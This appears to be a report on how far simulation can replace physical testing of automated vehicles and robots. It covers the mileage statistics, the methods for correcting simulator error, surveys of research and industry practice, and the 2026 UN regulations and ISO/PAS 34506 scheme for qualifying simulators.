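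Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco propose using simulation for broad coverage, then replaying critical cases and simulated failures in vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests. Replaying the simulated failures would have exposed the false alarms about their end-to-end system. It would not have exposed the false confidence in their modular system, because that system passed all eight simulated runs on the hard course. Some of the vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests should therefore cover scenarios that the vehicle passed in simulation, especially those with obstacles that are hard to detect or manoeuvres close to the limits of steering or grip.

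## Statistics: how much road testing simulation can replace

A few dozen real runs can show whether a car usually stops for a pedestrian, but not whether it causes a fatal crash once in 100 million miles. Simulation can reduce the number of real runs a team needs, and how much depends on how rare the failure is and how well simulated results predict real ones.

### The distance needed to show a low fatality rate

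Let λ be the number of deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, a team has to drive without a death until this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20/λ ≈ 3/λ.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this to the 2013 death rate for human drivers in America, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and calculated a required distance of 275 million miles. They also calculated the distances required for less serious outcomes and for more ambitious claims, all at 95% confidence.

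| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a drive with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

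A single death during the drive raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet of 3,000 could do it in five months but would expose the public to cars whose safety was still unproven.

The calculation assumes that the test miles resemble those the car will drive in service, and that the car and its software stay the same. It also ignores everything engineers knew beforehand. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, considers that omission unrealistic because developers take many precautions that justify some confidence before the first drive. The contributor prefers to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

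Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car has half the human fatality rate, and the only alternative is ten times the human rate. Driving 30 million miles without a death reduces the probability of the higher rate from 10% to 0.5%. If the alternative is instead twice the human rate, the same drive reduces its probability only to 6%. Failure-free driving can therefore rule out a terrible car fairly quickly, but it takes much longer to rule out one that is slightly worse than a human driver.

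### Sampling error and model error

Simulated miles are cheap, but a team can't simply add them to the real ones. An average over N simulated runs contains two kinds of error:

expected squared error = (μ_sim − μ_real)² + σ²/N,

where μ_sim and μ_real are the averages over unlimited simulated and real runs, and σ is the spread of the simulated results. The second term is sampling error, which shrinks as N grows. The first is model error, which does not depend on N at all.

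Running more simulations makes the estimate of the simulated failure rate more precise, but doesn't correct for its difference from the real rate. Suppose a car fails 5% of a set of scenarios in reality but 3% in simulation. If 3 of 100 simulated runs fail, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 8.5%, which includes the real 5% rate. If 300 of 10,000 fail, the interval narrows to 2.7% to 3.3% and no longer includes the real rate.

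Real runs have no model error, but a small number of them leaves a large sampling error. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that after 20 successes in 20 trials, the 95% interval for the success rate still extends down to 83.2%. By the same formula, the interval for the bottle-collecting boat, which succeeded in all 15 of its field trials, extends down to 78%. Distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials of each controller, and more if the trials are not independent because they share a set-up or an operator.

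### Correcting a large simulated sample with a few real runs

The method of control variates uses real runs to measure the simulator's error and simulated runs to cover more scenarios. A team runs n scenarios both in simulation and on the vehicle, and k others in simulation only. It then estimates the real average as

μ̂ = average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + β × average of G over the k simulated runs,

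where F is the real result, G is the simulated result in the same scenario, and β is a weight.

Suppose β = 1 and the car's closest distance to an obstacle averages 6.0 m over thousands of simulated runs. In 30 paired scenarios, it averages 5.5 m in simulation and 5.2 m on the track. The simulator overstates the distance by 0.3 m, so the corrected estimate is 5.7 m. This is higher than the 5.2 m from the track because the 30 paired scenarios happened to be harder than average.

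A constant offset in the simulator cancels out, so only the scatter matters. The variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = Var(F − βG)/n + β²·Var(G)/k.

The value of β that minimises it is [k/(k + n)]·Cov(F, G)/Var(G), and substituting that gives

Var(μ̂) = [Var(F)/n]·[1 − ρ²·k/(k + n)],

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across scenarios. With ample simulation, k/(k + n) approaches 1 and the variance falls by the factor 1 − ρ². Each real run then counts as 1/(1 − ρ²) runs, which is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 2.8 at 0.8 and about 10 at 0.95. With limited simulation, the gain cannot exceed 1 + k/n. A team with five simulation-only runs per pair can gain a factor of six at most, even with a perfect simulator.

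*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives these formulas for testing vehicles and robots and measures the savings on a car and a four-legged robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tests a closely related method on a robot arm that picks up and places objects.

| Test | Real runs | Correlation (ρ) | Largest possible saving in real runs (ρ²) | Measured saving |
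|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, closest distance to another vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | 99% | 83% |
| Four-legged robot, speed error | 200 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| The same, with a learned correction | 200 | 0.62 | 38% | 6% |
| Robot arm, controller trained on one task | 60 | 0.72 | 52% | Over 25% |
| Robot arm, general-purpose controller | 60 | 0.59 | 35% | Over 20% |
| The same, without the hardest starting position | 60 | −0.05 | 0.3% | None |

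At intersections, 138 paired runs and 781 simulated ones were as informative as 807 real runs. The simulator reconstructed scenes from drives recorded with the same driving software. The closest distance to another vehicle probably depends mostly on the scene, so its simulated and real values could correlate strongly even if the simulator modelled steering and brakes poorly. The walking robot's speed error depends much more on its motors and its contact with the ground, and simulation was almost useless in that test. The two tests used different simulators, but they suggest that the reduction in real runs measured on traffic scenes may not carry over to tests of vehicle control.

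For the walking robot, Luo and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. They write that matching the result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. However, the training used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6%, roughly the reduction that 12 extra runs would give.

Badithela and colleagues use a method called prediction-powered inference, which fixes β at 1. With a large simulated sample, this reduces the variance only if the correlation ρ is greater than σ_G/(2σ_F), where σ_G and σ_F are the standard deviations of the simulated and real results, or greater than 0.5 if the two are equal. Random differences between runs lower the correlation, so for each real starting position they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions.

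In a check with up to 50,000 simulated runs, the confidence interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000. The remaining uncertainty was about the simulator's error, which only more real trials could reduce. Badithela and colleagues also warn that the intervals in *Sim2Val* can be too narrow when there are few pairs, because a small sample may underestimate the variance. Their own intervals are valid for small samples, which is one reason their savings are well below ρ². *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for robots that do fine manipulation.

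### Making rare crashes frequent

Importance sampling attacks sampling error by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic and giving each crash less weight to compensate. If situation x has probability p(x) in traffic and q(x) in the test, then

crash rate ≈ (1/N)·ΣA(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where A is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, the tested car crashes in 5% of those cases, and it never crashes otherwise. A team would need about 2 million ordinary trips to see ten crashes. If every test includes a cut-in, it needs only 200, and the estimated rate is 10/200 × 1/10,000, or one crash per 200,000 trips.

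This works less well for long drives, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio for every manoeuvre by every vehicle. If a test makes each of 100 manoeuvres 10% more likely than in traffic, a run containing all of them gets a weight of about 1/14,000. Other runs get very large weights, and a few of them can dominate the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* by altering only selected vehicles at critical moments. All other traffic followed patterns measured on real highways.

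In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should attempt a dangerous manoeuvre. On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of 400 m drives, compared with 0.000016% in ordinary simulated traffic. After the results were weighted to correct for the added dangerous manoeuvres, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, a speed-up of 2,100 times.

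A reported speed-up of about 100,000 times comes from tests on two physical tracks, where a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. The crash estimates took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision as a calculated 25 million and 21 million tests in ordinary traffic. The estimates settled, but nobody could run millions of track tests to check that they were correct. They could also have settled too early. A type of crash that occurs in 1% of the test runs has a 21% chance of not appearing in 156 of them, and it might have a large weight in the estimate. The tests varied only the traffic and the road layout, not the weather.

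How well the method works also depends on how accurately it predicts which situations are dangerous for the car being tested. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) warns that test traffic designed around substitute models of the car may not suit the real one and can lead to "catastrophic failures" of the evaluation, and it proposes adapting the traffic to the car. In the 2023 study, however, the same test traffic worked without adjustment for a second simulated car, with a speed-up of about 1,000 times.

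### Bounding the error of a single run

Control variates estimate an average, while conformal prediction gives a margin of error for the next run. A team measures the simulator's error in n matched runs, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. With 99 braking tests and α = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest error. If it is 0.8 m, the simulated stopping distance for the next test will be within 0.8 m of the real one with at least 90% probability. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but the old and new runs must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) notes that exchangeability is a weaker condition than requiring runs to be independent and identically distributed.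 The paper treats each complete robot run as one sample, which matters because successive moments of the same drive are closely related.

Runs in a simulator and runs on hardware are generally not exchangeable. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured the effect on a program that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from camera images. Using synthetic images, they set margins that should have contained the true answer 90% of the time. On real photographs of a model spacecraft, the margins contained it only 80.4% of the time under soft lighting and 66.0% under a harsh lamp. The program gave a plausible but wrong range with no warning in 8% of all cases under soft lighting and 18% under the harsh lamp.

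Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two sets of errors, which is the largest difference in any outcome's probability between the two sets. Chenni and colleagues reduced the loss by altering the synthetic images to look like the real ones. This raised coverage to 92–94%, but the margins in their example images became about eight to ten times as wide.

Another approach is to add the measured gap to the simulator and then test the controller. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) does this for small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. If N random runs in this modified simulator are all safe, the chance of an unsafe run there is below ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, N is about 300, which matches the "3 divided by the rate" rule in the mileage calculation. The controllers that passed also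 worked on the real robots. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a bound on the gap that varies with the vehicle's state and command, so one inaccurate region doesn't have to widen the margins everywhere.

### Few real failures, new software and missing situations

Control variates break down when the real sample contains hardly any failures. If a car crashes in one scenario in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that 200 paired runs will contain no real crash. The real results are then all identical, so their correlation with the simulated results is undefined and the estimated variance is zero. An analyst who overlooked this would report a crash rate of zero with no uncertainty.

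Even with enough crashes, a simulator would have to predict them individually. For rare events,

ρ ≈ √(share of real crashes that also occur in simulation × share of simulated crashes that also occur in reality).

If both shares are 80%, ρ is 0.8, and the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate the fatality rate to within 20% fall to about 3.2 billion. Even with such a good simulator, that distance is impractical for a test programme. For common failures the formula is less accurate, but the savings can also be modest. In the earlier example of 100 scenarios, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.46, so each real run would count as about 1.3 runs.

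Because crashes are rare in testing, teams can instead measure something continuous, such as the closest distance to another vehicle. But a better average does not guarantee fewer crashes. A car that always stays 3 m away is safer than one that averages 4 m and hits something in 1% of runs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates only averages and may miss such rare failures. Conformal prediction has a similar limit, because a guarantee at level 1 − α needs at least 1/α − 1 matched runs to give a finite margin. A 99.9% guarantee therefore takes at least 999 runs.

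A software update can invalidate all these corrections. Suppose the simulator omits a steering delay that hardly affected the old controller, and the new controller is more sensitive to it because it has higher gains. If the simulator overstated the closest distance by 0.3 m for the old version and overstates it by 1 m for the new one, the old correction leaves the estimate 0.7 m too high, and the confidence interval would not reflect this error. An importance-sampling test may also concentrate on situations that were dangerous only for the old version.

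In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) reused some of the old data. They trained a neural network on 5,000 results from five earlier versions of a driving program to predict how the current version would perform in a given scene, then corrected its predictions with 200 results from the current version. This reduced the variance of the performance estimate by 38.4%, making it about as precise as an estimate from 325 current-version results alone. The "real" results in this test came from a closed-loop simulation, so the test does not show how much road testing the method would save. In a second test, results from the United States reduced the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15–20%. The correction still needs new runs of the current software in the conditions where it will drive.

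None of these methods can account for situations that are missing from both the simulated and the real sample. Suppose 1% of a car's driving in service is on ice, where it crashes 100 times as often as elsewhere. If neither sample includes ice, the estimated crash rate will be about half the true one, however narrow the confidence interval. The traffic data that Feng and colleagues used in 2021 came only from dry highways in daylight, so even a perfect estimate based on that data would apply only to those conditions. A team can add icy roads to both samples and use measurements to estimate how often the car will encounter them, or it can keep the car off the road in freezing weather.

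## Developers' reports and the rules for vehicle approval

Statistical corrections such as control variates need paired results from simulation and real vehicles, which companies rarely publish. Outsiders therefore depend on reviews of academic research, interviews with engineers and the companies' own statements. New approval rules will require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible, but the rules don't specify how closely simulated results must match real ones.

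### What 235 studies examine

Lambertenghi and colleagues produced the broadest survey of research on the reality gap in automated driving. In May 2026 they searched the academic database Scopus for English-language, peer-reviewed work published since 2018. They found 4,195 publications, of which 235 met their criteria.

| Feature | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the gap | 179 | 76% |
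| Focus on perception alone | 84 | 36% |
| Focus on actuation alone | 21 | 9% |
| Make a direct or matched comparison of simulation and reality | 132 | 56% |
| Measure vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration or steering | 37 | 16% |
| Report collision rates | 26 | 11% |
| Report pass/fail or disengagement rates | 8 | 3% |
| Use more than one family of metrics | 61 | 26% |
| Release no code, data or other artefact | 188 | 80% |

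Another 19 studies examine actuation together with other parts of the gap, bringing the total to 40, or 17%. None treats localisation as a main part of the gap, although seven examine position estimates in some way. This omission is notable because late or drifting position estimates stopped both a small racing car and a drone in the experiments described earlier.

Some of the 132 direct comparisons are between simulated and recorded camera images or lidar scans, which requires no driving, rather than between matched runs of a controller. Of the 235 studies, 147 (63%) include no real or simulated reference for steering, brakes and vehicle dynamics in their evaluation. Of the 136 studies whose methods involve actuation, 58 use a real vehicle for at least part of the comparison. Fifteen studies propose a way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality but do not test whether it works.

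The four families of metrics cover sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only three studies use all four. Using several families matters because a simulator error can change the result of one test and not another. A study that measures only brake response cannot establish whether the error changes any test results. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for shared sets of paired tests that count false confidence and false alarms separately and distinguish routine scenarios from borderline ones.

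CARLA appears in 45 studies, and CarMaker and Unity, a game engine, in 16 each. Gazebo appears in at least five but no more than 11. The mapping covers only automated driving on roads and excludes the drones, boats and rovers for which Gazebo is a common choice, so these counts don't measure how widely roboticists use it.

Counting papers shows what researchers work on, but not which simulators or methods transfer well. The 45 CARLA studies could include many failures, and related papers may reuse the same platform and data. Unsuccessful methods and unpublished company tests are probably underrepresented. The categories depend on judgement. Three reviewers agreed well (kappa 0.79) when they all classified the same ten pilot studies, but they divided most of the later screening between them. They could not determine how many studies trace a simulator error to a changed test result.

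Only five studies release a dataset and two release both code and a dataset, so other researchers can rarely recalculate the error rates or check whether a published correlation depends on a few runs.

### What engineers trust simulation for

For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems at nine companies. Three worked in China, two in Sweden, and one each in Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. Six of the companies had more than 10,000 employees, and the smallest had two to ten. The interviews averaged about an hour, and participants could correct their transcripts.

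The participants trusted simulation most for running large numbers of scenarios, including rare or dangerous ones, and for isolating faults early in development. Two favoured moving suitable tests from the track into simulation because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Participants also thought a simulator could be good enough for testing planning or control but not for perception or hardware timing. They used hardware-in-the-loop or vehicle-in-the-loop tests for hardware faults and communication delays.

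They described several ways in which results failed to carry over:

- **Sensors:** Simulated materials, reflections, lighting and shadows differed from real ones, and the resulting perception errors could spread to planning and control.
- **Computers:** A neural network could behave differently after engineers compressed and converted it to run on the vehicle's smaller computer.
- **Scenarios:** Automated searches for dangerous situations sometimes produced traffic that would be unlikely on a real road.
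- **Missing objects:** Simplified scenes left out things that turned out to matter in real driving.

The second problem can arise even with a perfect model of the car and its surroundings, because the software under test has changed. The participants' remedy was to adapt the network to the vehicle's computer and then repeat the simulated tests. Tests of the adapted network would catch wrong decisions, but catching late decisions also requires running it on the vehicle's own computer or simulating a realistic delay.

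The interviewees reported few problems with tyres, steering lag or brakes. This fits the small share of research on actuation, and car companies may already model their vehicles well enough for ordinary driving. But nine interviews are weak evidence that a problem is rare. Even if the companies were a random sample, a problem that affected 28% of all companies would have a 5% chance of affecting none of the nine. The sample was not random, since Song and colleagues recruited seven participants through existing contacts. They also relied on participants' accounts rather than test records, so the interviews provide no error sizes or failure rates.

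Earlier interview studies had raised many of the same concerns, including simulation fidelity and scenario coverage. Song and colleagues cite one by Beringhoff and colleagues, which identified 31 challenges in testing automated driving, and another by Lou and colleagues, which combined interviews, questionnaires and a literature review to compare academic research with industry's needs. Song and colleagues list 13 challenges, but the studies grouped problems differently, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Their study mainly adds an account of how companies decide when they have tested enough.

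The participants reported no universal threshold for that decision. They combined requirements set before testing, scenario coverage, success rates, road mileage and engineering judgement. One described releasing software in stages, each with a mileage target. Another said it is hard to know how much road data is enough to call a system mature. Deadlines and equipment shortages also affected how much testing they did, and sometimes led teams to accept known limitations.

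### What companies say they do

Companies' public statements often describe a simulator's purpose without showing how closely it matches a vehicle. *How General Motors is simulating its way to autonomous driving*, an Associated Press report published in The Vindicator in October 2026, describes General Motors' driving simulator in Warren, Michigan. Hundreds of volunteers have sat in a real car surrounded by a 360-degree simulated scene while researchers measured their eye movements, stress and sweating. GM is preparing an "eyes-off" system for 2028, which will let drivers look away from the road.

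These tests are mainly about the driver. If an eyes-off system hands back control at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car travels another 30 m for every second the driver takes to respond, so GM needs to know how people react after looking away. The tests cannot show how the car's tyres and brakes would behave in an emergency, because the car is not driving on a road.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has published a method for testing collision avoidance that ties the choice of scenarios and the pass criteria to a stated objective. In February 2026, it also announced a "world model", a learned simulator that generates matching data for several sensors. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who discuss both, class the announcement as a description of capabilities, not independent validation. They recommend checking whether such simulators remain accurate when the car leaves the recorded path, whether other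 road users respond plausibly, and whether the data for different sensors are consistent. A simulator that passed these checks would still need an accurate vehicle model to predict stopping distances.

Wayve, a British developer of driving software, contributed to the new ISO document on simulation. In Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, its policy lead calls simulation "at the core of any credible safety case". This policy statement is not evidence of how accurate Wayve's own simulator is. Bosch and NVIDIA have published more on method. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, both companies' frameworks assess a simulation against the specific claim and decision it has to support.

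Companies sometimes also publish the total distance their software has driven in simulation. This figure measures the amount of testing but cannot replace validation, because driving more simulated miles does not reduce model error. To interpret the total, an outsider would need to know how many simulated tests the company repeated on real vehicles, how it chose them, how large the errors were, and how many tests passed in simulation but failed on the real vehicle. It would also help to know how many miles repeated old scenarios and how many involved difficult manoeuvres.

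One participant in Song and colleagues' study said developers rarely share comparable results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures. Companies have commercial reasons for this, but they could publish error rates for a defined set of tests without revealing their software. Participants suggested common standards and industry-supported benchmarks.

### Two UN rules and their legal status

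On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) but also has members from other continents. It approved two texts because countries follow two systems of vehicle regulation.

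| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Approval of vehicles, which participating countries recognise | Common technical requirements for national rules |
| Vehicles | Cars, buses, goods vehicles and some small four-wheelers | Passenger and goods vehicles |
| Next step | Takes effect unless too many countries object | Countries write it into their own law |

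Regulation No. 185 was still legally a draft in June, although news reports that month described the rules as adopted. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of them object. The six months end on 30 January 2027, which fits the January start date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

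Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the Chinese government is preparing mandatory national standards to implement the global regulation, with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. A Level 3 system can require a human driver to take over, while a Level 4 system needs no human backup within the conditions it is designed for. A developer whose simulation satisfies the global regulation may therefore need to provide further evidence in some countries.

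### How virtual, track and road tests combine

Both UN rules require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests, and to show that each test environment is credible and suits its purpose, according to Highways News. Neither allows simulation to replace physical tests entirely. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal for the global regulation, says manufacturers must also run a safety management system, present a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles in service. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

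Simulation, track tests and public-road tests have different strengths. For a car approaching a stopped van, a manufacturer might simulate thousands of combinations of speed, road friction and van position. Track tests could then measure the real brakes and repeat some of the simulated cases, including ones too dangerous to try in traffic. Driving on public roads could reveal situations nobody had thought to simulate, such as a van with an open door that the perception software fails to recognise.

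Physical tests therefore provide direct evidence about the vehicle and show how far to trust the simulated results. The choice of tests matters as much as their number. A manufacturer that only drives a few easy routes on the road might gather some direct evidence about the vehicle, but would learn little about the simulator's accuracy, because those drives would not test its predictions for emergency braking.

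UNECE's earlier 2023 guidelines on testing automated driving cover the link between simulation and reality in more detail. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that the guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical results, and that manufacturers should justify any use of a simulator beyond the scenarios in which they validated it. A manufacturer that validated its simulator against the car on a dry track at 50 km/h would thus need to justify using it for wet roads or for 100 km/h.

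UNECE's experts are still working out how to apply the new rules. A draft guidance document covers the credibility of simulations and "confirmatory testing", in which assessors check the manufacturer's evidence with further tests (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The experts planned to revise it for a meeting in September 2026. A first workshop on applying the rules took place on 15 October, and its organisers intend to recommend changes where needed (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

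### How close a match is close enough

Lambertenghi and colleagues say that researchers still have to turn the aims of the UNECE guidelines into measurable criteria for particular claims. Some narrower procedures set limits, including the ISO standards for vehicle dynamics and the AD-VILS platform, which has a 76.3% pass mark. But each limit applies to a particular manoeuvre or scoring method, so a manufacturer could not use it for every simulated test.

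Choosing a limit is hard partly because the same modelling error can look large or small depending on how engineers express it. In the earlier example of the stopped van, the real and simulated cars both brake at 6 m/s², but the simulator omits a 0.2-second brake delay.

| Initial speed | Simulated stopping distance | Real stopping distance | Error in metres | Error as a share of real distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
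| 30 km/h | 5.8 m | 7.5 m | 1.7 m | 22% |
| 50 km/h | 16.1 m | 18.9 m | 2.8 m | 15% |
| 80 km/h | 41.2 m | 45.6 m | 4.4 m | 9.7% |

The simulator would meet a tolerance of 2 m at 30 km/h but not at 80 km/h, while a tolerance of 10% would reverse those results. Neither tolerance suits every purpose. To decide whether the car would hit a van, engineers need to know the error in metres and the gap between the car and the van in the test. If the simulated car stops 3 m short of the van, the simulator's prediction of no collision is correct at 50 km/h but wrong at 80 km/h.

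Knowing the cause of an error helps justify using the simulator at other speeds. If track tests show that the whole difference comes from the 0.2-second delay, engineers can predict the error at 80 km/h from tests at 30 and 50 km/h, or add the delay to the model. If they know only that the simulator was 1.7 m off at 30 km/h, they can't tell whether the error will stay constant or grow in proportion to speed or its square. A few track tests at the highest speed would be a better check than many more at the lowest.

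A tolerance must also allow for differences between real runs. If a car's stopping distance varies by 1 m between repeated track tests, a single real run cannot establish that a simulator is accurate to 20 cm. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest leaving a result undecided when plausible simulator errors could change it, and using such cases to choose the next physical tests. This seems better than marking every simulated run pass or fail, because it puts track time into the cases where it could change the conclusion.

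Lambertenghi and colleagues also suggest stricter pass criteria where false confidence would do more harm than a false alarm. In the van example, a manufacturer might require the simulated car to stop at least 5 m short. That would prevent the missing delay from causing a wrong pass at any of the three speeds, but the simulated car would also fail some tests that the real car would pass. They recommend reporting the resulting increase in false alarms.

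### Three levels of qualification in ISO/PAS 34506

In November 2026, Highways News reported the publication of ISO/PAS 34506:2026, the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the project.

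The scheme covers how the simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. Problems in earlier experiments show why all three matter.

| Level | What an assessor needs to know | Example from earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Whether simulated results match real ones | In CARLA's J-turns, the car leaned about a tenth as much as the real one |
| Development process | Whether the developers built and checked the simulator carefully | A bug in the simulation scripts for the Oz weeding robot caused a false alarm |
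| Use | Whether testers run suitable tests with the right settings | Every J-turn that began 0.5 seconds after CARLA placed the car failed |

A simulator can perform well in a few comparisons with real vehicles even if its fitted model contains errors, because those errors can cancel out. Records of how engineers measured and fitted each parameter make such errors easier to find. Even a carefully developed, accurate simulator can give misleading results if testers misuse it, for example by changing Gazebo Classic's time step without recalculating its contact settings.

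Manufacturers can use the scheme to support an application under Regulation No. 185, but they must still meet the regulation's own requirements. The scheme's principles can also apply to ships and aircraft, according to Highways News. The scheme could therefore help developers of autonomous boats and drones, although they would need other physical measurements, such as water resistance and rotor thrust. Wayve's policy lead wants later versions to cover the latest simulation methods. Learned simulators are an obvious candidate, because engineers cannot inspect a neural network's physics as they can inspect a tyre formula.

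### Physical checks in Euro NCAP ratings

Euro NCAP gives new cars in Europe safety ratings, which inform buyers and are separate from the legal approval needed to sell a car. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe Euro NCAP's virtual-testing protocol, in which a manufacturer first qualifies its simulation model and physical tests then verify the virtual results. Simulation can therefore extend physical testing to more scenarios, but physical tests are still needed.

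The protocol's procedure allows idealised perception, meaning the simulated car can receive correct information about the objects around it. This is reasonable for testing how the car brakes or steers once it has detected a hazard, but it does not test whether the real car would detect the hazard in time, which was the weakness of the modular Donkey Car system. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore say that qualification under the protocol does not show that a car has robust perception or performs well outside the tested conditions.

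The protocol's two-step design reduces the risk that a manufacturer will submit results from a simulator that only looks accurate. It does so more effectively if the physical tests check scenarios that the vehicle passed in simulation, especially those it passed by a small margin.

### Where open-source simulators stand

The UN rules require a credible test environment that fits its purpose, and assessment under ISO/PAS 34506 covers a simulation's performance, development and use. Both focus on the evidence for a simulation rather than its licence or price. A manufacturer that provided this evidence could presumably use Gazebo, while a commercial program with a guessed tyre model could fail.

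However, qualifying Gazebo as a whole would make little sense, because it can load different physics engines and each user supplies the vehicle model, friction values and controller delays. An assessor would need to examine a specific version with a specific engine, vehicle model and settings. Gazebo's default wheel contacts might be adequate for a delivery robot moving at walking pace, but they would be hard to justify for a car swerving on a wet road.

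Open code has the clear advantage that an assessor can inspect how the engine calculates contact forces. But a volunteer project has no obligation to produce the records that an approval authority may want. The manufacturer would probably have to document the checks itself, while a commercial supplier could offer them as part of its product. Small companies that choose Gazebo to save money may therefore spend more on assembling the evidence than they would have spent on commercial software.

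Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a new version of a simulator can match reality better in some conditions while changing the results in others, so users need to reconsider the earlier evidence for every affected claim. In 2026, Gazebo's developers upgraded DART to fix a bug in joint position limits. A team whose model used those limits for steering would have had good reason to repeat its tightest turns, but probably no need to repeat a test of straight-line braking. Teams can decide which tests to repeat only if they have recorded which software version and settings produced each result.

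ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, is working on a common way to exchange information about simulation quality. A shared format would make it easier to compare Gazebo with commercial tools on the same manoeuvre, provided companies also publish the real-world measurements. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that researchers would still have to establish how the exchanged quality measures relate to a test's validity.
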